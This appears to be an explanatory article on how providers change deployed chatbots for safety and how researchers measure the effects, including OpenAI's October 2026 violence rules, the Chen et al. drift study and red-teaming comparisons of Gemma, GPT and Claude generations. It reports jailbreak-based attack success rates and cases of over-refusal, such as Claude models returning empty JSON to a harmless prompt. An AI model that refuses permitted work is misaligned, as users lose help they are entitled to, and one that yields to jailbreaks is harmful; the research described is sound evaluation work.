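# Safety Updates to Deployed Chatbots and Their Effects on Performance

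## How providers change a chatbot after release

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on computers that their providers control, and people use them over the internet. A provider can therefore change its chatbot at any time, for everyone at once, and users may see no sign of the change. Providers retrain their models, rewrite the models' instructions, add filters and send some requests to other models. They make many of these changes to stop people from using the chatbot to hurt others or themselves.

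A post-release update is any change to a chatbot already in public use. It is a safety update if the provider makes it mainly to block misuse or reduce harm to users. People disagree about whether safety updates make chatbots safer and whether they reduce accuracy, helpfulness or access for users. Both answers depend on which part of the system the provider changed, because the parts fail in different ways.

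### What a user talks to

The core of a chatbot is its model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people chat. The provider has to train the model again to change them.

A message to ChatGPT passes through several components besides the model that answers it. Software called a router chooses which of several models will answer. The system adds the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. A classifier, a separate model that flags requests or answers as harmful, may scan the message, and another may scan the reply. If a classifier flags something, the system can refuse or pass the request to a fallback model, which is usually weaker. Account-level rules determine which of these components apply, based on the user's estimated age, past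 violations and subscription. The order of these steps differs between providers, who rarely publish it.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes to a deployed chatbot into three layers. Changes at the model layer alter the weights, either through more training or through quantization, which stores the numbers less precisely to reduce the computing power needed. The system layer includes the system prompt, classifiers, routing, search components, tools and the amount of computation the model may use for an answer. The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot app and the programmers' interface, as well as swaps of the model in the middle of a session. They argue that current AI rules apply mostly to the model layer, while many of the changes happen outside it.

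### OpenAI's violence-prevention changes of October 2026

OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists a post titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, published on 30 October 2026. It is a useful running example because it involves nearly every part of the system just described.

In February 2026 a school shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated tools had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for graphic descriptions of gun violence, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*. Several human reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders had the account deactivated instead, and the shooter opened a new one. In April, as families of the victims prepared to sue, OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes training ChatGPT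 to distinguish ordinary talk about violence from threats and planning. British Columbia sued in September and eight US states followed in October, according to the French report *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, which also translates part of OpenAI's October post. None of the press reports quotes OpenAI giving the lawsuits as its reason for the changes. The evidence for a link is the timing, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

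Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) give the fullest accounts of what OpenAI announced:

- Users of every age will get vaguer answers about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, including on points that other websites already cover. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, including the weapons and how the attacker got them, and it will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm attacks did. The user's age and reason for asking make no difference. People can still ask how an attack affected victims and how to spot warning signs.
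- When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with any information that someone could misuse.
- ChatGPT will be able to cut off a chat in which a user seems fixated on violence or on doing somebody serious harm. After several such endings OpenAI may pause the account.
- Teenagers will lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing suggests violent intent.

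OpenAI also said it had strengthened its age prediction, which uses a person's behaviour and other signals to estimate whether they are under 18. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can prove their age through an outside company, Persona.

On the day of the post, OpenAI had only promised these safeguards, which were to start rolling out "in the next few weeks", with no date for any single one. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI did not define a warning sign or give the number of chats ended, accounts paused or adults wrongly treated as minors. OpenAI did give one figure, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September, but those referrals were made before the new rules existed, so they don't show whether the rules work.

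Harrison Dupré describes the chat logs of the man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, who reportedly asked ChatGPT for help with his gun's safety catch just before the killings. He was 20, so the teenage limit on practical weapons information would have missed him, and only the rule about warning signs in recent chats might have applied. The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded a harsher measure than an account pause by signing up again.

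### Five ways to block a newly found misuse

Suppose a provider learns that people are using its chatbot to study past attacks in order to copy them. The provider has five main ways to respond. OpenAI gave no timetable beyond those few weeks, so the speeds below are rough estimates based on the work each step involves.

Further training is the slowest change. Staff collect or write examples of the bad request, pair them with the answers they want, adjust the weights and then test the result, which normally takes weeks. It also has the widest reach, because the same weights produce all of the model's answers. Training that makes the model more cautious about a massacre can also make it more cautious about a medieval siege and, less probably, a tax form. On a test, this would appear as a regression, a worse result than the previous version's. In a post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI described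 tracking a model's performance before and after deployment for this kind of training.

Providers decide whether to rename a model after retraining it. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was updating GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, without changing the model's name. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reproduces the notice. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI's newsroom listed an "October 2026 update" to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which kept their names with the month added. On 26 October, it listed a model with a new name, GPT-6.1 Terra, with an addendum to the system card of GPT-6 Astra. A system card is the provider's published report on a model's tests and safeguards, and an addendum covers a later update.

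Providers can change a chatbot far more quickly by adding an instruction to its system prompt. A line telling the model not to reconstruct past attacks, for example, can go live within hours and be removed just as fast. The instruction is then present in every conversation, including unrelated ones. This is mostly harmless, but a model may apply a loosely worded instruction to borderline cases, such as a crime novelist or a pupil writing about the First World War. Users can also fairly easily talk a model out of following an instruction, and safeguards in general are weaker in long chats. Gizmodo reported OpenAI's admission that its model's safety performance can degrade as an interaction goes on. The model's name stays the same after the change. Outsiders usually cannot see the new instruction, which is why Abraham and Bucknall left the content of system prompts out of their study.

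The main advantage of a classifier is that the provider doesn't have to change the main model, so requests that the classifier does not flag get the same answers as before. Building a new classifier takes days or weeks because it needs examples to learn from, but changing the threshold at which an existing one flags a request takes minutes. Some classifiers can handle a new kind of misuse without retraining. For example, OpenAI has published written teen-safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model that takes a policy as text and judges content against it, so an editor can change the rule by changing the wording. Classifiers also flag some harmless requests. These errors are called false positives, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that are flagged. Because few people are planning an attack, even a low rate can mean that most flags are mistakes.

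A better classifier can reduce such mistakes without letting more harmful content through. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a new tool for detecting abuse images. In early tests with partners, the tool flagged 48 per cent fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. The tool goes first to selected partner organisations, so the figure does not measure its effect on ChatGPT's users, but it does show that a filter's unwanted effects can decrease as well as increase after release.

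Rerouting sends the risky part of a conversation to a different model. A provider that already has a router and a suitable model can make this change in a day by adjusting settings. In the same October 2025 notice, OpenAI said it would route sensitive parts of conversations to the updated GPT-5 Instant. The company presented this as a way to give more helpful answers, and for someone in distress it may well have been one. A fallback model is weaker in general but can still be better at the specific task it is used for. Rerouting can disrupt the rest of the conversation, however, because a different model may reason less well or lose track of what was said. The name on the screen does not have to change, and although OpenAI said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, this helps only users who think to ask.

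Finally, a provider can limit access by switching off a function for some accounts or suspending them. A suspension takes effect at once, but limits for a whole age group take much longer because the provider first has to work out who belongs to it. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rolling out a separate version for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 August 2026, almost a year after OpenAI (2025) had described sending users it identified as minors to "a more protected version of ChatGPT". Anthropic restricts access to adults, and Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* notes that it asks users for a birthday showing that they are over 18. Teenagers have little incentive to answer truthfully, and an adult who writes like a teenager can lose access by mistake. OpenAI considers how severe a violation is and whether it was repeated before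 acting against an account, and it accepts appeals. Because these limits change neither the model nor its name, two people using what appears to be the same ChatGPT can get different answers to the same question.

Providers often combine these methods. For example, OpenAI has described a system change, in which a separate model writes short-lived "safety summaries" of facts relevant to a serious safety concern, and it also trained ChatGPT to use those summaries more carefully. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly which method implements each of the October 2026 rules. Ending a chat automatically must require some kind of detector, and the teenage limits depend on age prediction. The rule about past attacks could be implemented in the weights, the system prompt, a classifier or all three, and its side effects will depend on which.

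### Snapshots, aliases and the two ways in

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. An alias is a model name that stays the same while the snapshot behind it changes. Programmers like aliases because their software picks up the newest version automatically. But an alias can mislead anyone comparing results over time, because the snapshot behind it may have changed between tests.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall found that this name has referred to several successive models. Anthropic warns in its documentation that its aliases "update over time". Google states that its automatically updated alias always points to the latest stable Gemini model. Only two of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently refers to.

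Choosing a snapshot by its date fixes the weights, but the provider can still change a classifier or a routing rule around them. To score providers, Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in behaviour or in the system that no disclosure links to a named version and an effective date. By that definition, even a publicly announced change can be silent. OpenAI's October post was reported worldwide, but according to Bot Mutiny it set no date for any of the new rules, and none of the reports mentions a model version. Someone who finds in December that ChatGPT has become vaguer about a historical bombing will know that OpenAI planned such a change, but they can't tell whether that rule or some other change produced the answer unless OpenAI later supplies the version and date.

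Developers can also use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it text. The developer writes the system prompt, so the provider's instructions for its own app are normally absent. The provider also knows much less about the user. It has no chat history from which to guess the user's age, and it cannot alert a parent. It may still run classifiers on API traffic, perhaps different ones from those in its app. Developers name the model they want, whereas in the app a router may choose it. Some doubt remains about which model responds, because no provider in Abraham and Bucknall's sample disclosed in its API responses how it had routed a request.

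Researchers tend to prefer the API because a script can send it thousands of questions, but OpenAI announced its October rules for ChatGPT. A study that uses the API might therefore correctly find no change there and still miss a change in what a teenager sees in ChatGPT on a phone.

### Three costs inside "worse performance"

When people complain that a chatbot has got worse after a safety update, they may mean any of three things.

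A chatbot may perform worse after a safety update for several reasons. The model may have lost ability, so it tries to answer but makes more mistakes. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax when it comes from training a model to be safe or to follow its developer's intent. The model may instead be as capable as before but refuse harmless requests or hedge needlessly, which is called over-refusal. Or a weaker model may have answered in its place.

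A single test score can hide which of these happened. Let *a* be the share of questions the main model gets right when it answers, *r* the share of questions the system refuses, *f* the share it sends to a fallback, and *b* the share of those that the fallback gets right. If the refused and rerouted questions are no harder than the rest, then

score = (1 − r − f) × a + f × b

In an invented example, a chatbot answers every question itself and scores 80 per cent, then scores 72 per cent after an update. The model's own accuracy may have dropped to 72 per cent. The system may instead be refusing a tenth of the questions (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or sending a fifth of them to a fallback model that gets only 40 per cent right (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72). Lost ability calls for more training or a return to the old weights. Over-refusal calls for a more accurate rule about what to refuse, and substitution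 calls for a stronger fallback or flagging fewer questions. Publishing only the total score leaves out the information needed to choose between these repairs.

Measuring over-refusal requires someone to decide what counts as harmless. A criminologist who asks how a past attacker obtained a rifle has a good reason, but OpenAI has said that ChatGPT will refuse regardless of the reason. The argument for this policy is that ChatGPT cannot check anyone's reasons and that detail can encourage imitation. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* quotes the company's worry about comparisons that "could amplify an attacker's notoriety". The argument against it is that the information is often easy to find online, so refusing may offer little protection, while the criminologist loses a useful answer each time. OpenAI has published no measurement that would show whether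 the protection justifies the loss. Its policy treats the refusal as correct, but a tester who labels the question harmless will count it as an error, so OpenAI and the tester will report different over-refusal rates for the same system.

### What would show that an update caused a loss

Showing that a safety update made a chatbot worse requires running the same tests before and after the update, with nothing else changed. The questions, settings, account type, grading method and means of access (app or API) must all stay the same. Each question needs several runs because a chatbot can answer it differently each time. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, but Abraham and Bucknall warn that this does not guarantee that the same snapshot will still be available the next month.

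A decent test of the October rules would need at least four groups of questions. The first would ask for what OpenAI now forbids, such as a reconstruction of an attack, and refusals there would show that the rule was working. The second would ask for what OpenAI says it still allows, such as help in recognising warning signs. The third would cover related subjects such as military history, gun law and thrillers, and the fourth would have nothing to do with violence. More refusals in the second and third groups would be over-refusal. More wrong answers in the fourth would suggest that the model had lost ability or that another model had been substituted, so the tester would have to find out which model had replied. The tester would also have to run the whole set separately on adult and teenage accounts.

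When a provider changes two things at once, a single before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Separating the effect of OpenAI's safety summaries from that of the accompanying training would require testing both the old and new models, each with and without the summaries, which only OpenAI can do.

Comparisons by outsiders almost always fall short of this standard, but they can still be useful. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens. Mint's *Is OpenAI's 'ChatGPT For Teens' Unsafe?* reports that some protections performed worse after the teen version launched than before, and that referrals to crisis hotlines fell. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* adds that alerts to parents often came late or never. Safety itself therefore declined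 after an update that OpenAI had promoted as a safety improvement. The results are good evidence that the product was failing at its purpose when it was tested, but weaker evidence that the teen version caused the decline, because OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT between the two rounds of testing.

Safety gains are hard to measure, even for the provider. OpenAI wrote in its post on sensitive conversations that those showing psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can significantly change the numbers it reports. The same must be true of conversations with people planning a massacre. Still, OpenAI has access to both the old and new systems and can switch off one rule at a time. Anyone else who wanted a fair comparison for the October rules had to test ChatGPT with their questions before the rollout began.

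## Tests of the same chatbot at two dates

Outsiders cannot switch a provider's safety rules on and off, but they can ask a chatbot the same questions some months apart and compare the answers. The best-known study of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT. The study measured both safety and performance, so its results are a good place to look for a trade-off between them.

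### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

OpenAI offered two dated snapshots of each model through its API, one from March 2023 and one from June. Chen and colleagues sent the same questions to all four snapshots, with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1 to keep randomness low.

Two of the tasks were mathematical. In one, the chatbot had to say whether a number was prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) or composite. In the other, it had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by adding up the squares of its digits and repeating this with each result. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

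To test programming, Chen and colleagues used 50 recent easy problems from LeetCode, a website that automatically runs submitted code against a set of tests. To test safety, they wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly and labelled every reply by hand. They then asked the same questions inside a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safeguards. They tried only one jailbreak, a popular prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot.

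| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct (1,000 questions) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers, correct (500) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Code that ran and passed as delivered (50) | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code that passed once extra text was gone (50) | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered (100) | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
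| Same questions answered under the jailbreak (100) | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

In the last two rows, a lower figure is safer. GPT-4 became safer and worse at mathematics, and its safety changes, of 16 and 47 questions, are too large to be chance. GPT-3.5 got better at mathematics, but its safety barely moved, so its results don't show a trade-off between the two. It answered six more of the 100 plain sensitive questions and four fewer of the jailbroken ones, which could easily be chance.

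The pattern does not hold on other tasks either. Chen and colleagues ran both models inside an existing program that answers questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent, while GPT-3.5's fell by almost nine points. GPT-4 scored so low in March partly because it sometimes wrote the right answer in a form that the program could not read. On 467 visual puzzles, both models improved by about two points.

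The study did not test harmless questions that merely resemble harmful ones, so it provides little evidence about over-refusal. Its closest test used 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent of them in March and 22.1 per cent in June, sometimes replying that as an AI it had no personal opinions. Whether that was an error depends on whether a chatbot should give opinions on subjects such as America's future standing in the world, and OpenAI may well have wanted the change. It is harder to defend the change in GPT-4's replies to the sensitive questions, which shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because the model stopped explaining why it was refusing.

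GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all the poll questions in June, but 27 per cent of its answers had changed since March. To find out how much of this was randomness, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice and compared the two sets of answers. The March runs differed on 2.8 per cent of questions and the June runs on 7.0 per cent, so most of the 27 per cent was a real change. This simple check is still rare. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the repeated tests done since and criticises all of them for not reporting the smallest change they could have detected.

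Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and that this was behind several of the declines. When they asked it to answer yes or no in square brackets about 200 research abstracts, it complied 99.5 per cent of the time in March and 0.5 per cent in June. The June version still put its answer in brackets, but it capitalised the first letter, which counted as a failure. When they asked it not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in its replies to the sensitive questions, compliance fell from 74 to 19 per cent. This result is hard to separate from the safety change, because the June version refused more of those questions and its stock refusal began with "Sorry".

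Tests that combine instructions give better evidence. GPT-4 could add a comma to every word, or remove quotation marks, about equally well in both months. When it had to do both to the same sentence, its score fell by 24 points from the first month to the second.

### What happened to the prime numbers

Many people remember the much larger changes reported in the study's first draft, from July 2023. In that draft, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, while GPT-3.5's had risen from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. Many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, however, Zou called it "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was improving or declining.

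The draft and the later version tested the same models on different questions. The draft's 500 numbers were all prime, so a model could get full marks by answering "prime" every time, without doing any arithmetic. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed this when they reran the experiment, so in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) they tested the four snapshots on 500 composite numbers. They found that GPT-4 had mostly switched its guess, from nearly always answering "prime" in the March version to nearly always answering "composite" in the June version. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way.

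Simple rules for answering show how much the choice of questions matters. The last of the three rules below depends only on the final digit. Chen and colleagues later used numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5.

| Rule for answering | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
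| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| "Composite" if the last digit is even or 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |

A model that switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite" would fall from 100 per cent to zero on the all-prime test. On the balanced test it would score 50 per cent both times, which is the right result because it could not tell primes from composites at either date.

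In the later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 randomly chosen composites, which produced the 84.0 and 51.1 per cent in the first table. The June version of GPT-4 almost always answered "composite". It got 12 of the 500 primes right, which is the draft's 2.4 per cent, and 499 of the 500 composites, for a total of 511 out of 1,000.

If the March version did as well on the primes as it had in the draft, it got 488 of them right, so it must have got about 352 composites right to reach 840. That is 70 per cent of the composites, close to what the last-digit rule would achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with any factor below 30 so that no such shortcut would work, and the March version did very badly on the ones they kept.

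This suggests, but does not prove, that the March version was using the last digit, and its written working strengthens the suspicion. In the example Narayanan and Kapoor quote, it listed every possible factor of 19,997 and then declared that none of them divided the number, without doing any division. In another reply it said that 4,323 was not divisible by 3, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323. Chen and colleagues, however, checked eight of its answers by hand and judged the reasoning mostly sound. Seven of the eight conclusions were correct.

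The questions told GPT-4 to think step by step, an approach known as chain-of-thought prompting, which often improves answers to problems that need reasoning. In March this raised its accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent. In June it made almost no difference because GPT-4 ignored the instruction, and its replies averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]". Anyone who had built a program around that prompt did lose a method that used to work, even if the method had never tested numbers properly.

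### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar objection to the programming result. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which make code display neatly in a chat window but stop LeetCode's judge from running it. In the draft, Chen and colleagues counted all such answers as failures without checking whether the code inside was correct. In the later version, they stripped out everything that was not code, and GPT-4's fall of 42 points became a gain of 18. The gain is only nine problems out of 50, so it might be luck, but there is no sign that GPT-4 had lost its ability to program.

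The formatting still mattered to developers who had asked for code only and fed it straight into their software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they object to confusing ability with behaviour. On their account, a model gets its abilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which providers do not repeat for an update. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, mostly affects which abilities the model shows in reply to a prompt. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the study demonstrated a loss of ability. In slides from October 2023, they added that slightly different prompts would bring the old abilities back.

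Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the primes and the code. Their argument is weaker as a general rule, because fine-tuning can suppress an ability so thoroughly that ordinary users never see it again, and they say that suppression is one of its purposes. A suppressed ability is effectively lost to someone who doesn't know the new prompt. The distinction between lost abilities and changed behaviour matters more to the provider, which may be able to fix changed behaviour easily.

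The corrected programming result has not been repeated as widely as the original one. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite the fall from 52 to 10 per cent but leave out the rise to 70. They also describe the fall as happening without any change of version, although the study compared two versions with different dates.

### Losses that an overall score hides

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Its accuracy fell modestly, from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, but it changed 12.2 per cent of its answers. If every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about 8 per cent of the answers became wrong and about 4 per cent became right. The fall in average accuracy would then understate how many correct answers were lost to a doctor relying on GPT-4.

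To address this problem, Chishti and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology propose that companies using a chatbot in their software sort their tests by what could go wrong, set a minimum score for each group, and hold back an update that fails any of them. A company might require 95 per cent of the chatbot's database code to pass and all its structured data to be in the right format. Separate minimums would prevent better database code from making up for badly formatted data, as it could in a single average.

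They tested the idea on seven Claude models through the web interface, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. The prompts covered login functions, checks on user input, and structured output such as JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data. The models handled database and login code consistently well, but not JSON tasks. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list of items, and Opus 4.5 added unrequested material around its output. On a prompt with missing data, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns, while the older and smaller Haiku 3.5 produced the output. If the request was harmless, this appears to be over-refusal where few people would look for it.

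These results are suggestive at best. Chishti and colleagues generated the answers by hand, chose their pass marks by intuition and reported examples instead of scores for each group. They also compared small models with large ones, which differ for reasons unrelated to updates. Still, the experiment shows that performance on one kind of task can change independently of performance on another, and that a company can detect this with a couple of dozen prompts.

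### Attacks on successive models

Much of the newer work compares whole generations of a model. Users experience a new generation as an update when their chatbot switches to it, although a model with a new name is not strictly a post-release update. If safety work accumulated, each generation should be harder to misuse than the one before.

Google's Gemma models, which anyone can download, do not follow that pattern. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated search for successful attacks against four generations and used a separate language model to judge whether each reply was harmful. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that drew a harmful reply, was 21.3 per cent for Gemma 1, 19.0 for Gemma 2, 33.7 for Gemma 3 and 12.3 for Gemma 4.

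Mitra repeated the search three times for each model, from different random starting points (seeds). All three results for Gemma 3 (32.9 to 35.2 per cent) were above all three for Gemma 2 (9.7 to 30.6 per cent), but three runs each are too few to establish statistical significance. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, two of which separate the results completely, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. Mitra does not claim significance and describes the pattern only as directional. When Mitra sent the models 400 standard harmful requests without any search, Gemma 3 again gave harmful replies more often than Gemma 2 (11.3 per cent against 5.2 per cent).

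The first version of Mitra's paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, which gave Gemma 3 an attack success rate of 68.7 per cent. The judge found nothing harmful in about half of those replies. When a larger model checked 46 replies that the judge had labelled harmful, it agreed on only 34.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The success rate of attacks asking for help with cybercrime fell from 83 per cent in Gemma 3 to 2 per cent in Gemma 4. For misinformation, the rate rose from 17 per cent in Gemma 2 to 80 per cent in Gemma 3, and was still 53 per cent in Gemma 4, the safest generation overall.

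Mitra suggests that Gemma 3's result may be due to Google having just added image processing, which may have disturbed the earlier safety training. But Gemma 3 was also larger than Gemma 2, and Google may have changed its training data or methods. Gemma 4 also processes images, and it did better than any of the others.

A fixed set of questions can miss a change of this kind. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested compressed copies of the same Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models on simplified versions of well-known benchmarks. On the two safety-related benchmarks, Gemma 3's scores were within two points of Gemma 2's. Those tests asked for yes-or-no judgements about text and requests, so a model could do well on them and still fail against a determined attacker.

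Fan and colleagues also tested three other families of open models. Across 40 comparisons between successive generations, scores rose or fell by an average of eight percentage points, whereas chance alone would have produced a change of about two. Nearly half of the changes were declines. The researchers recommend testing each new version instead of relying on an old score, which seems sensible, although they tested only small models.

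Commercial models show mixed results as well. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 hostile prompts to two generations of four model families and had people rate the replies for harm. The overall attack success rate rose from 19 per cent for GPT-4o to 27 per cent for GPT-5, and from 9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62 to 55 per cent for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39 to 34 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, which may have made them more useful to people with good intentions, but the study included no harmless prompts to test this.

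The changes are somewhat uncertain because different people did the rating in each round and, for some models, the paper's main text gives lower first-round figures than its appendix.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found GPT-5 clearly safer than GPT-4o. The study used a language model to play a user drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories over 20-turn conversations. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o encouraged or flattered the user, or otherwise did harm, about three times as much as GPT-5. This result is compatible with that of Ford and colleagues because the tests measured different things. Ford and colleagues sent single requests for help with illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, whereas the simulated user in the 2026 study needed the chatbot to disagree with them.

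*DelusionEval* (2026) found large but uneven progress among OpenAI's models. GPT-4 Turbo discouraged self-harm 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 30.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 20.3 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 70.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. On violence, the first three scored between 5 and 8 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.0 per cent.

### Repeated medical tests

Doctors ran many of the other repeated tests, usually by testing a chatbot on exam questions or clinical guidelines and repeating the test later. These tests measure accuracy, so they should show whether years of updates, including safety updates, have made chatbots worse at medicine.

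Chatbots' exam performance has mostly not worsened between test dates. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports GPT-4's results on 191 British medical licensing questions in June 2023 and December 2024. Accuracy rose from 88.0 to 93.7 per cent with multiple-choice options and from 68.1 to 81.7 per cent without them. The paper gives the larger gain a p-value of 1.00, which looks like a mistake, since chance would not normally produce a net gain of about 26 questions out of 191. In *Performance stability despite iteration*, Wang, Qin and Wu (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 the same 600 Chinese licensing questions as their predecessors and found little change in performance.

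Smaller tests of clinical advice found mixed results. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* followed ChatGPT-4 for 180 days. The chatbot got 47 of 51 yes-or-no questions right at the start and 50 at the end, but its multiple-choice score rose for the first 15 days and then fell below its starting level. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared answers to 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Seven of Gemini's answers changed, as did five of Microsoft Copilot's and four of ChatGPT's. Some of the new answers were closer to the guidelines and some were further away.

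The dental study *Evaluation of the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Based Chatbots* tested ChatGPT-4o with the same questions about injured teeth in three successive weeks. The answers differed significantly between the first and second weeks, but not between the first and third. If the researchers had stopped after two weeks, they might have reported a lasting change.

These results make a large, lasting loss of medical accuracy unlikely. They can't rule out a small loss from safety training, because providers were also improving their models in other ways. A ten-point gain from better training could easily hide a two-point loss from added caution.

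### From a change to its cause

When a chatbot scores differently on two dates, the provider may have changed the model or another part of the system. The difference may also be due to chance or a fault in the test. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

Chen and colleagues compared dated snapshots from 2023, so they knew that the version had changed. They thought it likely that OpenAI had given the June version of GPT-4 a stronger safety layer, but they did not know what else OpenAI had altered. It might have trained the model to write shorter answers, which would explain the missing reasoning steps, and to format code for the chat window. Both changes could be unrelated to safety. The study therefore can't show that GPT-4 had an alignment tax, although people have often cited it as evidence of one.

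Researchers who test a single named version tend to blame a silent update when its behaviour changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on one dated GPT-4o snapshot, with eight runs in May 2026 and eight in June. An effect that had been strong in May was exactly zero in every June run, and the paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. The tiny p-value it cites only makes chance an unlikely explanation, and broken test software might also produce exactly zero eight times in a row.

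Chishti and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from much less evidence. A database function that Sonnet 4 had written passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a hint that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure. But they also found that some prompts passed in one run and failed in another, so ordinary randomness would explain the failure just as well.

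Running a test twice on the same day is not always enough to measure that randomness. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared chatbots' ratings over several weeks. Every model's answers differed more between consecutive days than within the same day. The paper lists changes in routing, model updates and new material on the web as possible reasons. A tester who estimates noise from same-day repeats could therefore mistake ordinary day-to-day variation for the effect of an update.

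A model's behavior can change between dates even when its version is fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested the same version of a model in June and again in August. One measure of bias had halved, while a closely related one was exactly the same. The model had also begun refusing two questions about veterinary matters. Because the version was fixed, the paper attributes the differences to the system serving the model. It adds that the provider may have changed a policy, such as how often the model reasons before answering, without changing what the model could do.

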